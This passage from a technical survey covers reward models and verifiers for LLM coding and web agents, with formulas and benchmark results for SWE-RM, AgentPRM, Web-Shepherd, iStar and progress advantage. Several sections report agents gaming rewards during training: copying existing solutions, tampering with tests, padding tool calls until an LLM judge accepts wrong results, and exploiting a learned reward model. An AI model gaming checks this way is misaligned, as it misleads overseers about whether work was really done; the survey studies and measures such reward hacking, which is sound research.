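A verifier that recognises such a patch as correct loses accuracy for it. Let q be the share of recorded failures that are really correct, and suppose the verifier scores them like other correct patches. Then

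measured AUC = (1 − q) × true AUC + q × 0.5

If q is 20%, a true AUC of 0.85 becomes 0.78, close to SWE-RM's published values. Nobody has measured q for these attempts, so SWE-RM's true AUC could be noticeably higher than the published values or about the same.

The audit also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original patches or problem texts from memory. The narrow test passes an agent that remembers the name get_annotation but may fail one that solves the problem independently. Success on such a problem can therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

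SWE-RM wasn't trained on SWE-bench Verified, but its training tasks come from similar sources and are often less thoroughly checked. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt solved, which excludes many impossible ones. But this filter doesn't remove tasks whose tests accept some correct patches and reject others, and those tasks teach a verifier to predict the quirks of the tests.

Alibaba's Qwen team tried to filter such tasks with an agent that reads the repository and checks whether the tests match the instructions. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports 76% precision and 87% recall for this check when the agent can also see the reference patch. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but not on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in its audit and later reported that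 the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Policies that exploit the reward

Tests check the final code, not how the agent produced it. In training runs that *The Verification Horizon* examined, the agent retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of these passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47.3% of the time. After task filtering and monitoring of the agent's behaviour were added, the share of problems solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three benchmarks, while the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

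Reading an agent's trajectory can therefore reveal cheating that tests miss, such as a copied solution. But a verifier trained only on test results would learn to count copied solutions as successes, so it needs separate labels for cheating.

Policies can exploit learned verifiers too. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for general agents, a policy learned to fill tool calls with increasingly complex code until an LLM judge accepted wrong results. Verifier B's collapse may have had a similar cause, but the training curves can't show whether it did.

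### Critics trained on real use

A patch that passes tests may still be one that the user throws away. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier on about 150,000 pieces of work from the coding platform OpenHands. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who built Plan-RewardBench.) Each piece runs from a user's request to the agent's declaration that it has finished. The main label is code survival:

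survival = lines from the agent's commits that remain in the final version / all lines in those commits

If 150 of 200 lines remain, survival is 0.75. Only 4% of the work has this label, because most of it can't be traced to a commit. A language model marked 24 features in each record, such as insufficient testing, misunderstood instructions or a frustrated reply from the user, so that the rest of the work could be used too. The verifier learned to predict these features along with survival.

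Verifiers trained only on benchmark tasks predicted code survival with an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Training on real survival labels raised the AUC to 0.65, and adding the 24 features raised it to 0.69. The second gain depends on how survival is turned into a training target, since two other methods gave 0.51 and 0.54 with the same features. Survival is also an imperfect label, because bad code can remain when nobody checks it and users may rewrite good code for other reasons.

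Wang and colleagues also report a gain of 15.9 points over random choice when the verifier picks the best of eight attempts on SWE-bench Verified. That figure covers only the 148 problems where some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the gain across all 500 problems is 4.7 points. Four of the eight attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5. The verifier's gain was smaller when it chose among four attempts by one model, at 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus, so part of the larger gain may come from recognising which model wrote the attempt.

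Stopping at the first attempt that the verifier scored above 0.5 took 1.35 attempts on average and gained 17.7 points. That result needs checking, because a benchmark-trained verifier gained 12.9 points from the same rule even though it did 12.3 points worse than random when choosing among eight attempts.

Other work from 2026 changes what the verifier produces or removes the separate verifier. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a verifier to give reasons with its verdict, which raised accuracy on held-out trajectories from 57% to 78%. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the policy compares its own attempts to refine the test reward, while still ranking every passing attempt above every failing one. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics to advise a coding agent while it works, pointing out errors and warning it when its budget is running low. Their advice raised the share of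 SWE-bench Verified problems solved by between 5.6% and 16.0% across six agents.

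## AgentPRM: learning the value of each step from rollouts

SWE-RM gives one score to a finished attempt, and labeling single steps by hand, as in CUARewardBench, is slow. Deriving step labels from the agent's own rollouts takes less work, because a step that usually leads to success was probably a good one. Two unrelated methods, both named AgentPRM, use this idea to train process reward models.

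### Value and advantage

Both methods apply to an agent's steps the quantities that Lang and colleagues used to credit replies in a conversation. A state s is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and a is its next action:

- The state value V(s) is the expected final result if the policy carries on from s.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected final result if the agent takes action a and the policy then carries on.
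- The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the two values are probabilities of success. The advantage is positive when an action is better than the policy's average action in that state. All three quantities depend on the policy, since a strong agent can recover from states where a weak one would fail.

In this invented example, an agent has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and it succeeds half the time. Each action always has the same effect, so the value after a step equals the action value of that step:

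| Step | Failed attempt | Value after | Advantage | Successful attempt | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes to the shelf | 0.60 | +0.10 | Goes to the shelf | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2 | Picks up the mug | 0.70 | +0.10 | Picks up a bowl | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Heats the mug | 0.85 | +0.15 | Swaps the bowl for the mug | 0.70 | +0.35 |
| 4 | Puts the mug in the fridge | 0.30 | −0.55 | Heats the mug | 0.85 | +0.15 |
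| 5 | Puts the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.00 | −0.30 | Puts the mug in the cabinet | 1.00 | +0.15 |

The failed attempt (left) contains three good steps, and the successful one (right) contains a harmful step. If GRPO compares the two attempts only by their results, it assigns a credit of −1 to every step in the failed attempt and +1 to every step in the successful one. It therefore discourages the good step of heating the mug and encourages the harmful step of picking up the bowl.

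### Averaging what happened next

The first AgentPRM comes from Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*. It trains a reward model and a policy in alternation:

1. The policy attempts each training task several times, so that some states recur.
2. For each combination of state and action, a program averages the final results of all the attempts that passed through it. This average is the estimate of Q. A discount can make later successes count for less.
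3. The reward model learns to predict these estimates.
4. The policy writes alternative actions for the recorded states, the reward model ranks them, and an online form of DPO makes the better ones more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its version from the previous round.
5. The new policy makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If q is the reward model's prediction and Q̂ the estimate, the loss in the third stage is

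loss = −[ Q̂ · log q + (1 − Q̂) · log(1 − q) ]

If six of ten attempts that included a step succeeded, Q̂ is 0.6 without discounting, and the loss is lowest when the model also predicts 0.6. The fourth stage doesn't interact with the environment, which saves time when each action requires loading a web page or running a program.

Averaging helps only when several attempts reach the same state, and Choudhury notes that far fewer states were visited more than once. If a step occurs in only one attempt, its average is just that attempt's result, so a harmful step in a successful attempt still gets a high label. The reward model has to correct this by generalising from similar situations. In Sotopia-RL, labels of this kind produced a policy that did worse than one trained by imitation, but states probably recur more often in a text game with short commands than in open conversation.

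Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with a limit of 30 actions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model, first fine-tuned on examples, served as both policy and reward model. The table shows the share of 134 unfamiliar games it solved, with the policy acting alone and with the reward model choosing among 16 candidate actions at every step (in per cent):

| Training round | Policy alone | With the reward model choosing |
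|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 |

The third round improved the policy alone by only three games. GPT-4o solved 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1%, but both were only prompted, while the small model was trained on games of the same kind. Beating them shows that training on the task works, but it is little evidence for the value of step rewards.

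Measuring that value would require training a second policy on the final results alone, with the same number of attempts. Choudhury did not do this, arguing that outcome rewards are infeasible when tasks are long and access to the environment is limited. In the same passage, Choudhury acknowledges that several studies of mathematical reasoning found only small gains from process rewards over outcome rewards.

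The closest comparison is with InversePRM, a variant that learns its step scores from 10,000 expert demonstrations instead of final results. After one round, InversePRM reached 82.8% and AgentPRM 73.9%, but after two rounds they were almost equal, at 86.6% and 85.8%. Simply imitating the same demonstrations gave 63.4%. Both methods use step scores, so comparing them can't show whether step scores are better than outcome rewards.

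The number of attempts used for the main result is also unclear. The set-up section gives 10,000 per round, but in a later comparison the same scores are reported for training with 70,000.

### When the learned reward keeps rising

In one run with a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the policy's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while its score from the reward model kept rising. The policy had learned to produce actions that the reward model overrated. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once this began, but they all rose together. The problem was visible only in the real success rate, which takes new attempts in the environment to measure.

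Training a new reward model on the latest policy's attempts reduces the problem, which is one reason for working in rounds. Another remedy is to mix the noisy estimates with a more reliable one. In a second run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then replaced the target with

target = 0.5 × Q for the current policy + 0.5 × A for a reference policy

The advantage for the reference policy was estimated from 70,000 attempts, so it was less noisy. Training became steady, and the trained policy solved 82% of tasks, although the reference policy solved only 65%.

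Some shortfalls had causes other than the reward model. With the reward model unchanged, success in the first round rose from 73.9% to 82% when half the training states came from an expert's attempts. It rose to 84% when the policy received an extra instruction to explore different strategies during training. A reward model can only choose among the actions the policy proposes, so poor exploration can be mistaken for poor scoring.

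### Promise and progress

The second *AgentPRM* paper appeared nine months later. In it, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue that a step score should reflect both promise (how likely the agent now is to succeed) and progress (how much the latest step changed that likelihood). Promise is the action value, and progress is the advantage, which they compute as the difference between the values after two successive steps.

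The two are equal only if actions have predictable effects, as Xi and colleagues assume. On a live website, a server failure would lower the value after a good call, so the difference would make the call look like a bad step.

The model still outputs a single number per step. Progress enters through the training loss. If e(t) is the error in the predicted value at step t, the loss is, apart from constant factors,

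loss = e(t)² + β × [ e(t) − e(t−1) ]², with β = 1

If the model overrates two successive steps by 0.2 each, the second term is zero because the predicted change between them is still right. If it overrates one by 0.2 and underrates the next by 0.2, the second term is 0.16. Training therefore penalises errors that vary from step to step, the ones that would mislead a search over actions.

The targets come from temporal-difference learning, in which a model learns partly from its own later predictions. Let q(t) be the model's current prediction after step t, and d(t) the change q(t) − q(t−1). At the last step, the real result replaces the prediction. Without discounting, the target is

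target for step t = q(t−1) + d(t) + λ · d(t+1) + λ² · d(t+2) + …

With λ = 1, the changes add up so that every step's target is the final result. Xi and colleagues use λ = 0.95, so if the model predicts 0.5 at every step of a five-step attempt that succeeds, the targets are 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.98 and 1. Taken literally, the paper's formula adds both the real result and the model's prediction of it at the last step, which would count a success twice, so a reimplementation should use only the real result.

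They tested the reward model with beam search. At each step, the search keeps the eight most promising partial attempts, tries eight next actions from each and scores the results. The tasks were shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), moving objects in a grid world (BabyAI) and crafting Minecraft items (TextCraft). With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the scores were as follows:

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
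|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy, no reward model | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Final result as the label for every step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

With about 100 test tasks per environment, the small difference between the last two rows on BabyAI is not meaningful, but the WebShop gap is too large to be chance. WebShop attempts last at most six rounds, so the temporal-difference targets there are close to the plain labels in the third row. The WebShop gain therefore probably comes mostly from the progress term, and removing that term did lower performance.

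The test puts the outcome reward model at a disadvantage because it was trained to judge finished attempts but has to score unfinished ones. Beam search also requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but usually not on a live booking site. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents because they can't know in advance what their actions will do.

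Xi and colleagues also compared their targets with Monte Carlo estimation, which restarts the policy from every step. With 16 restarts per step, this took 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. It also gave worse results, 70.5 compared with 76.0 on WebShop. The Monte Carlo version labels a step 1 if any of its 16 restarts succeeds, so a state with only a 10% chance of success would get that label 81% of the time. Averaging over the restarts would have made a stronger baseline with the same number of sampled tokens.

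The AgentPRM paper reports that its reward model is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the others for best-of-N, which seems to mean that it reaches the same average result with an eighth of the sampled attempts.

### Step values and outcomes across nine tasks

*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of reward model, all based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on web, household, game and tool tasks. The first learned step values from a tree search, which branches out from promising states and averages the results below each branch. The second learned only from final results and derived its score from the model's token probabilities, an approach related to iStar. The third was an LLM judge.

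Each reward model chose the best of five attempts. The first column of figures is the average over nine tasks with an untrained policy. The others show the three tasks used to train the reward models, with a fine-tuned policy:

| Selection | Nine tasks | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one greedy attempt | 52.7 | 57.8 untrained, 61.4 fine-tuned | 71.6 | 66.6 |
| LLM judge | 52.1 | 60.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
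| Trained on outcomes | 54.7 | 66.4 | 94.8 | 70.6 |
| Trained on step values | 61.5 | 71.0 | 94.8 | 76.1 |

The model trained on step values did best on average, but on ALFWorld, the game that Choudhury used, the outcome-trained model did equally well. Training data may explain part of the difference elsewhere, because the tree search could run up to 200 completions for each task, while the outcome-trained model learned from 16 attempts. The two models also compute their scores differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of label.

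The step-value model also improved policies that weren't used to train it. It raised Llama-3-70B's average by 12.6 points, compared with 8.8 for the small model. But transfer wasn't reliable on every task. Qwen2.5-14B's average rose by 7.2 points, while its score on tasks that involve querying databases through tools fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

Xia and colleagues also removed parts of the reward model's input. The average score fell only slightly from 61.5, to 61.1 without the agent's thoughts and 61.2 without the environment's responses. Removing both lowered it to 58.3. On the maze game, removing both lowered the score from 80 to 44, presumably because a list of moves means little without the map.

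### Scoring steps against a checklist

Values estimated from an agent's results contain no information about the task beyond those results. *Web-Shepherd* adds some, in the form of human demonstrations and a list of subgoals. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to write a checklist for a web task and then judge after each proposed action whether each item is done, in progress or not done. The score of a step with L checklist items is

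step score = (1 / L) × Σ [ P(done) + 0.5 × P(in progress) ]

If the model is certain that two of four items are done, one is in progress and one is not done, the score is 0.625.

This measures completed work rather than the chance of success, so an agent that has finished three of four subgoals but made the fourth impossible still gets 0.75. Kim and colleagues describe related errors. The model gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information at the next step, and it sometimes invented checklist items, such as using a filter that the website didn't have.

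On WebArena-lite, a set of 165 web tasks, the agent proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest Web-Shepherd score. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate rose from 23.64% to 34.55%, or 18 more tasks. With GPT-4o, it rose from 31.52% to 39.39%. When GPT-4o-mini scored its own actions, it reached 24.24% with a checklist and 15.75% without one, below its 23.64% with no evaluator. Web-Shepherd cost about a tenth as much to run as GPT-4o-mini.

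The training labels treat the human demonstrator's action as right and most different actions as wrong, which is the same problem as with reference tool calls. Filters removed some valid alternatives from the actions labeled wrong, such as typing into a search box without clicking on it first, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that others may remain. They did not test Web-Shepherd as a reward for reinforcement learning, where a policy could exploit it.

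### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N needs one number per attempt, so a process reward model's step scores have to be combined. Suppose a model scores two four-step attempts as follows:

| Attempt | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a mistake, then repairs it | 0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Starts well, then slips | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

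Only ranking by the last score puts the first attempt ahead. The right rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the chance of eventual success, the last one already reflects everything before it, and the earlier dip no longer matters. Xi and colleagues use the last score, perhaps for this reason.

The product makes sense when each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones were, as in a proof where one false line invalidates the result. It suits agents less well when they can repair mistakes. It also penalises length, since four steps scored 0.9 multiply to 0.66 and eight to 0.43. The minimum suits tasks in which one bad step is fatal, such as deleting the wrong file, but one wrongly scored step can decide the ranking. The mean is less sensitive to single errors, but a policy can raise it by adding easy steps.

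When actions have predictable effects, adding up the advantages ranks attempts at the same task exactly as their final values do. The sum equals the final value minus the starting value, and all the attempts start from the same state. In the mug example, the successful attempt's advantages add up to 0.50, which is its final value of 1 minus the starting value of 0.50.

### Errors over 20 steps

Kim and colleagues measured how a reward model's errors add up over an attempt. They used WebRewardBench, where a model has to pick a human expert's action from five candidates. The WebArena part has 69 steps from 20 tasks, an average of 3.45 steps each. If errors were independent, the share of tasks with every step right would be roughly the step accuracy raised to the power 3.45. The last column applies the same calculation to 20 steps (all in per cent):

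| Evaluator | Single steps right | Whole task right | Expected if independent | Expected over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | 95.7 | 85.0 | 86 | 41 |
| Web-Shepherd, 3B | 85.5 | 60.0 | 58 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 15.0 | 12 | under 0.01 |

The simple calculation fits well, though with only 20 tasks, each counts for 5 percentage points. These figures also depend on having a reference checklist. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own checklist, whole-task accuracy was 80%, and in one part of the benchmark with unfamiliar kinds of website it fell from 61.2% to 43.8%.

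The last column does not predict how often an agent would fail. An agent can often recover from a wrong step, and an action that differs from the expert's may also work. But every benchmark step starts from the expert's path, while a real agent that has made a mistake is in a state the reward model may never have seen in training.

Longer attempts also make the value of each step harder to measure. If an attempt rises from a value of 0.5 to 1 over 20 steps, the average step adds only 0.025. An average of 16 restarts from a state with a value of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125, five times that gain. Reducing the error to 0.025 would take 400 restarts for each step, or 8,000 for the attempt. A trained model can do better by pooling data from similar states, but if it treats two different situations as alike, it repeats the same mistake wherever they occur.

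### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Outcome rewards assign the wrong credit to individual steps, but many of those errors cancel over enough attempts. In the mug example, the agent succeeds 35% of the time after picking up the bowl and 70% of the time after picking up the mug. If success gets a credit of +1 and failure −1, picking up the bowl gets an average credit of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, and picking up the mug gets 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40. The policy therefore learns to pick up the mug, even though nobody scored that step.

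Learning from the final result alone is slow because each result depends on every step. But if the check on that result is reliable, the policy can raise its reward only by completing more tasks. A learned step score adds a second model that can be wrong, and the actual success rate of Choudhury's policy fell by 12 points as it exploited such a score.

Despite the methods' names, the evidence for using step scores in training is also limited. Xi and colleagues report that reinforcement learning was more stable with AgentPRM than with other reward models, but they used the final step's score as the reward for the whole attempt, so AgentPRM acted as an outcome reward model. Xia and colleagues and Web-Shepherd's developers left reinforcement learning for later work.

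The case for step scores is stronger when an agent acts in the real world. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent making eight attempts to book a plane ticket. An outcome reward model could choose the best attempt afterwards, but the user would already have paid for tickets that can't be refunded. The evaluator has to intervene before the purchase. This argument doesn't apply in training, where the developer can use a copy of the website.

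If the policy never succeeds, GRPO has no signal to learn from, and a value model trained only on those failures would predict zero everywhere. The value model can help only if it has also been trained on successes from other tasks or on demonstrations.

Even an evaluator that judges unfinished attempts may not need step labels. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained a small model, Precog-RM, with only final results as labels to predict whether an unfinished attempt will succeed. It compares the agent's actions and the environment's responses with those from earlier successful and failed attempts at the same task. It ignores the agent's reasoning, which added no useful signal in their tests.

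On finished attempts at τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, its AUC within each task was between 0.93 and 0.95 for three agents. On medical tasks it was lower, between 0.78 and 0.87.

They then used the model during GRPO training on the retail tasks. When the model predicted an attempt's result with high confidence, the program stopped the attempt and used the prediction as the reward. This cut training computation by up to 47.3%, and the trained policy's success rate stayed within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO's.

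## iStar and progress advantage: step rewards without step labels

AgentPRM learns step values from many rollouts, and Web-Shepherd relies on human demonstrations. A policy's own training may already provide similar information. If training made an action more probable, it probably tended to lead to good results, so comparing the action's probability under two versions of a policy gives a score for the step. iStar trains a second model alongside the policy to make this comparison. Progress advantage compares two versions of a model that its developer has already released.

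### How two probabilities imply a reward

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference policy:

objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ) ]

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution raises the probability of each answer according to its reward:

π*(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

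Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. This let Rafailov and colleagues replace the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry loss with the log-ratio, which is how DPO works.

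An agent's attempt consists of several actions, with responses from the environment in between. The environment behaves the same way for both policies, so its probabilities drop out of the ratio. What remains is a sum with one term per action:

step reward = β log( π*(a given s) / π_ref(a given s) )

Suppose an agent on a shopping page can buy the right product (final result 1) or leave (final result 0). The reference policy chooses each half the time, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy then buys with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88%. Buying gets a step reward of 0.5 × log(0.88 / 0.5) = 0.28, and leaving gets 0.5 × log(0.12 / 0.5) = −0.72. The step rewards differ by 1, exactly as the final results do.

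These step rewards are advantages, like those in AgentPRM, except that the state value now includes the penalty. The optimal policy succeeds 88% of the time and incurs an average penalty of 0.16, so the page has a value of 0.72, and buying is worth 0.28 more. *From r to Q* (2024) works out the theory for single tokens, and *2D-DPO* (2024) shows that if actions have predictable effects, the log-ratios of an attempt add up to its total reward minus its starting value.

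A log-ratio doesn't show which steps the original reward was given at, though. *TreeBoN* (2024) notes that the log-ratio stays the same under reward shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing the best policy. For example, adding half a point for heating the mug and subtracting it at the end would leave every log-ratio unchanged.

The derivation assumes that the trained policy is the exact optimum of the objective, that the reference policy is the one used in the penalty, and that the reference policy gives every action nonzero probability. In practice, training only approximates the optimum.

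### iStar: learning step rewards from whole attempts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, introduced iStar, which repeats four stages:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at each task, and a checker or reward model sorts them into good and bad ones.
2. A second language model, normally a copy of the starting policy, supplies the step rewards. Each is β times the log of the action's probability under this model divided by its probability under the latest policy, with β = 0.05.
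3. The second model trains on pairs of one good and one bad attempt, using the DPO loss.
4. The policy trains on a combination of the attempt's result and the step rewards.

An "action" here includes the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. The DPO loss uses the latest policy as its reference rather than a frozen starting model.

For the fourth stage, iStar standardises the results of the eight attempts, as GRPO does. It also standardises all the step rewards from those attempts, then adds the two:

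credit for a step = episode advantage + α × step advantage, with α = 1

If a failed attempt has an episode advantage of −1, a step in it with a step advantage of +1.5 gets a total advantage of +0.5. So the policy can learn to repeat a good step from a failed attempt, which outcome rewards alone would discourage. The step advantage can also provide a training signal when all eight attempts at a task fail. In that case, the second model has no successful attempt at that task to learn from, so its scores depend on what it learned from other tasks.

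As in GRPO, standardising can amplify noise, especially early in training, when the second model has learned little.

The loss also depends only on the sum of the step rewards in each attempt, so dividing that sum among the steps relies heavily on generalisation. As with outcome rewards, it takes many overlapping attempts to show which steps made the difference. Luck is harder to separate out, because the loss can credit only the agent's own words, even if a negotiating partner just happens to give in.

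### What iStar gained

The main tests used WebShop and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent sees a picture of a room and pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can leave a box stuck for good. Success rates with 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, averaged over three training runs, were as follows (in per cent):

| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 80.1 | 85.6 |
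| RLOO, outcome only | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of the others. Adding iStar to RLOO raised the success rate by 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. GiGPO, which assigns step credit by comparing actions taken in identical states, scored 2.4 points below iStar on WebShop, but its score varied by 3.9 points between runs. All the figures are the best validation scores reached during training, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

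In Sotopia's role-plays, exact states almost never recur, so GiGPO can't be used. iStar needs only a label for each conversation, good if its goal score is above 6 and bad otherwise. On the hard scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.06 with iStar and 7.92 with GRPO when it talked to itself, and 7.16 and 6.68 when GPT-4o was the partner. These gains are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%, though Liu and colleagues report them as 14% and 48%. GPT-4o assigned the scores. The baselines did not include Sotopia-RL, which has GPT-4o rate each utterance.

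The ablations come from one training run each (success in per cent):

| Training signal | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (RLOO) | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| The game's own step rewards | – | 87.5 |
| Step rewards added to the result before standardising | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| A reward for every token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Rewarding each token separately did worse than rewarding each step, which supports the claim that very fine-grained credit is too noisy over long attempts. But iStar's WebShop score in this run is 2.6 points above its three-run average, so the gaps may be smaller than they look.

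The game's own rewards are a weak baseline. They give 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and deduct 0.1 for every move, but there is no extra penalty for pushing a box into a corner, a mistake that can lose the game.

In VisualSokoban, the policy took images as input, but the second model was a text-only Qwen model. It presumably scored the agent's written reasoning and moves without access to the image of the board. Results still improved, but it is hard to know what such a score measures. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the step rewards with labelled steps on any task. Their evidence that iStar identifies good steps is indirect, since it consists of the agent succeeding more often and its attempts becoming shorter.

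iStar matched RLOO's WebShop score in about half as many training steps. Each of those steps also trains a second model, so the saving in computation is smaller.

### Progress advantage: comparing two released models

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, skip the second model's training. Many developers release both a base model and a version that has gone through reinforcement learning. Progress advantage is the log-ratio between them:

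progress advantage of action a in state s = β log( π_RL(a given s) / π_base(a given s) )

In practice β is unknown, but as a constant factor it doesn't affect rankings. The method needs no labels or new training because the developer has already done the reinforcement learning. Scoring a finished attempt takes one pass through each model.

Under the assumptions given above, Oh and colleagues prove that the log-ratio equals the optimal advantage even when the environment is unpredictable. The step's original reward can't be recovered in that case, because doing so would require knowing the values of the states that might follow. The advantage depends only on the state and the action, so bad luck after a sensible tool call doesn't lower the call's score, whereas it can with Xi and colleagues' method.

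The paper's argument that the proof extends to training without an explicit penalty is weaker. Many algorithms clip each update instead, and the paper shows that a policy whose probabilities stay within a small range of the reference's must remain close to it. But clipping normally limits the change from the previous version of the policy, not from the base model, and hundreds of small updates can add up to a large change. A policy can also stay close to the reference without being the optimum of the penalised objective.

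The formula scores single tokens, so a developer has to combine the token scores into a score for each step and then for the attempt. Adding them up favours long attempts, because the trained policy's average score per action can never be negative. In the shopping example, it is 0.88 × 0.28 − 0.12 × 0.72 = +0.16. Oh and colleagues tried 25 combinations of rules, such as taking the mean over tokens and then the minimum over steps.

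### Choosing among eight attempts

The table shows success rates, in per cent, when each method chose among eight attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. AgentDojo is a set of office, banking and travel tasks.

| Selection | BFCL v4, multi-turn | WebShop | AgentDojo | τ²-Bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 |
| Random choice | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
| Self-Certainty | 34.5 | 22.0 | 85.6 | 64.0 |
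| DeepConf, least confident steps | 34.5 | 30.0 | 86.6 | 72.0 |
| WildReward-8B | 42.5 | 26.0 | 86.6 | 64.0 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
| Progress advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 |
| Perfect choice | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 |

Self-Certainty and DeepConf measure how confident the trained policy was. WildReward learned from conversations with users, and ThinkPRM from mathematical reasoning.

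Progress advantage had the highest average, 62.1%, compared with 54.6% for one greedy attempt. With Gemma4-4B as the agent, the averages were 38.8% and 33.4%. The gains come from WebShop and the airline tasks. On BFCL v4, progress advantage matched greedy decoding with both agents, and on AgentDojo it did worse. No selection method could have beaten greedy decoding on AgentDojo, because even a perfect choice among the eight attempts only equalled it.

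For each model and benchmark, these results use whichever of the 25 combinations scored best, an advantage the other methods did not have. With only 50 airline tasks, the best of 25 will look good partly by luck. Oh and colleagues also report a version that uses one combination for every setting. Its average rank among eight methods worsened from 1.50 to 2.44, which was still the best, ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 3.38. They chose that combination using the same benchmarks, so it still needs a test on new tasks.

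They also trained a version of AgentPRM for WebShop, which is a fairer comparison than a model trained on maths. Used to choose among Qwen2.5-7B's attempts, it solved 33 of 100 tasks, compared with 35 for progress advantage and 31 for random choice. The paper says AgentPRM "largely underperforms", but the difference is two tasks. Training the policy on WebShop with GRPO and comparing it with its own starting point raised progress advantage's score to 38, but the method is meant to avoid such training.

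### Predicting success and finding the failed step

For monitoring, the question is whether a score can separate successful attempts from failed ones. The table gives the AUC on τ²-Bench, averaged over four agents:

| Scorer | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| DeepConf, least confident steps | 0.67 | 0.45 |
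| Progress advantage | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Progress advantage did best on the airline tasks, while the judge was clearly better on retail. The airline figures are imprecise. For Qwen3-14B, which solved only 12% of the tasks, the 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant improvement in general. With one fixed rule for all settings, progress advantage fell to an average rank of 3.75, behind the judge at 2.00 and slightly ahead of ThinkPRM-14B at 4.12.

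When each model's plain log-probabilities also used the best of the 25 combinations, the average AUC was 0.68 for the trained policy alone and 0.70 for the base model alone, compared with 0.73 for the ratio. Comparing two models therefore helps, but much of the ratio's advantage over the confidence measures comes from a well-chosen rule for combining tokens.

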